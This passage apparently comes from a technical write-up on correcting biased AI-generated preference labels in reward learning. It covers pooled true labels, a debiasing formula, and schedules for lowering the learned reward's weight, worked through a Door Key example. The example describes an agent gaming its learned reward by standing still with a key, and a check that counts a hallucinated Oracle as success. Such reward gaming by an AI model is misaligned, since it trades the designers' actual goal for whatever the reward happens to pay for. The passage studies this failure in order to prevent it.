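Separation also removes much of what makes a language model useful. If the fitted reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, the agent is back to the sparse reward it could hardly learn from. The designer can help by adding the fitted value as a potential. The agent would then explore as if keys open doors, but holding a key wouldn't earn it anything in the long run. All of this depends on whether a language model's choices fit the bootstrapped-return model.

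### A few true labels among many

Another remedy for consistent errors is to combine many AI labels with a few labels that are known to be right. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that pooling the two sets corrects little of the error. Suppose that in rooms where the key doesn't fit, the AI labeller prefers holding the key in 90% of 10,000 pairs. True labels for another 200 pairs show that the key makes no difference, which counts as a 50% preference. The pooled preference is (9,000 + 100) ÷ 10,200, or 89%.

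Their correction has the AI label the 200 pairs as well, and uses the difference between the two kinds of label to estimate its bias:

$$L = L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large}} - \left(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{small}} - L_{\text{true}}^{\text{small}}\right)$$

Each $L$ is the average training loss for one set of pairs and one kind of label. In the example, if the AI prefers the key in 90% of the small set too, the corrected preference is 90 − (90 − 50) = 50%, and the key gets no extra reward. If the small set contains a different mix of pairs from the large one, the method reweights it, so a kind of pair that makes up 30% of the large set but 10% of the small one counts three times. For written answers, a language model can supply the probabilities needed for these weights, but those probabilities are harder to estimate for the states a game agent visits.

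Xia and colleagues tested their methods on summaries, dialogue and text with a given sentiment. The methods did better than simple mixing and nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels, although some of the tests used a model's judgement in place of human labels. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applied a similar correction to image generators and found the largest gains where the AI's labels differed most from people's.

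*Preference VLM* (2025) studies a setting closer to that of agents in an environment. It used a small amount of human feedback to adapt a vision-language labeller, and matched or exceeded earlier performance with up to 50% fewer human labels. The adapted labeller also worked on similar tasks, which needed 75% less new human feedback. When no human labels were used, filtering out suspicious AI labels made the errors worse, because the filter relied on the predictions of a reward model that had already learned from wrong labels.

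If the human annotators share the labeller's belief about keys, the estimated bias will be close to zero and the correction will change almost nothing. For beliefs about rules, the true labels should come from outcomes, such as the results of playing on from both states, as in the label audit. With 20 episodes per state, 200 pairs require 8,000 episodes, more than twice as many as the final agents in the reward-code study trained for. The small set must also include the relevant situations, since comparisons about keys can't show whether the labeller is wrong about lava.

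### Lowering the weight of the learned reward

A designer can also let the learned reward guide the agent at first, then reduce its weight once the agent starts receiving reward from the environment. Motif's message count differs from this schedule because it doesn't depend on whether the agent has succeeded at the task. None of the experiments in this section tested such a schedule, but the Door Key example shows how far the weight might have to fall.

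With a weight of $\alpha$ on the learned reward, the agent that stands still with the key receives $184\alpha$, and the agent that goes to the goal receives $24\alpha + 0.82$. Going to the goal yields more reward only when $\alpha$ is below 0.82 ÷ 160, or about 0.005. If the weight were 1 ÷ (1 + number of successes), it would fall below this threshold only after 195 successes, and an agent that has learned to stand still may never reach the goal that often. A schedule based on training time avoids this problem, but if the weight falls before the agent first reaches the goal, the agent receives zero reward everywhere it goes.

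Lowering the weight doesn't correct the learned reward, and it gives any fault in the environment reward more influence. In the oracle task, it would leave the agent with a check that counts a hallucinated Oracle as success.
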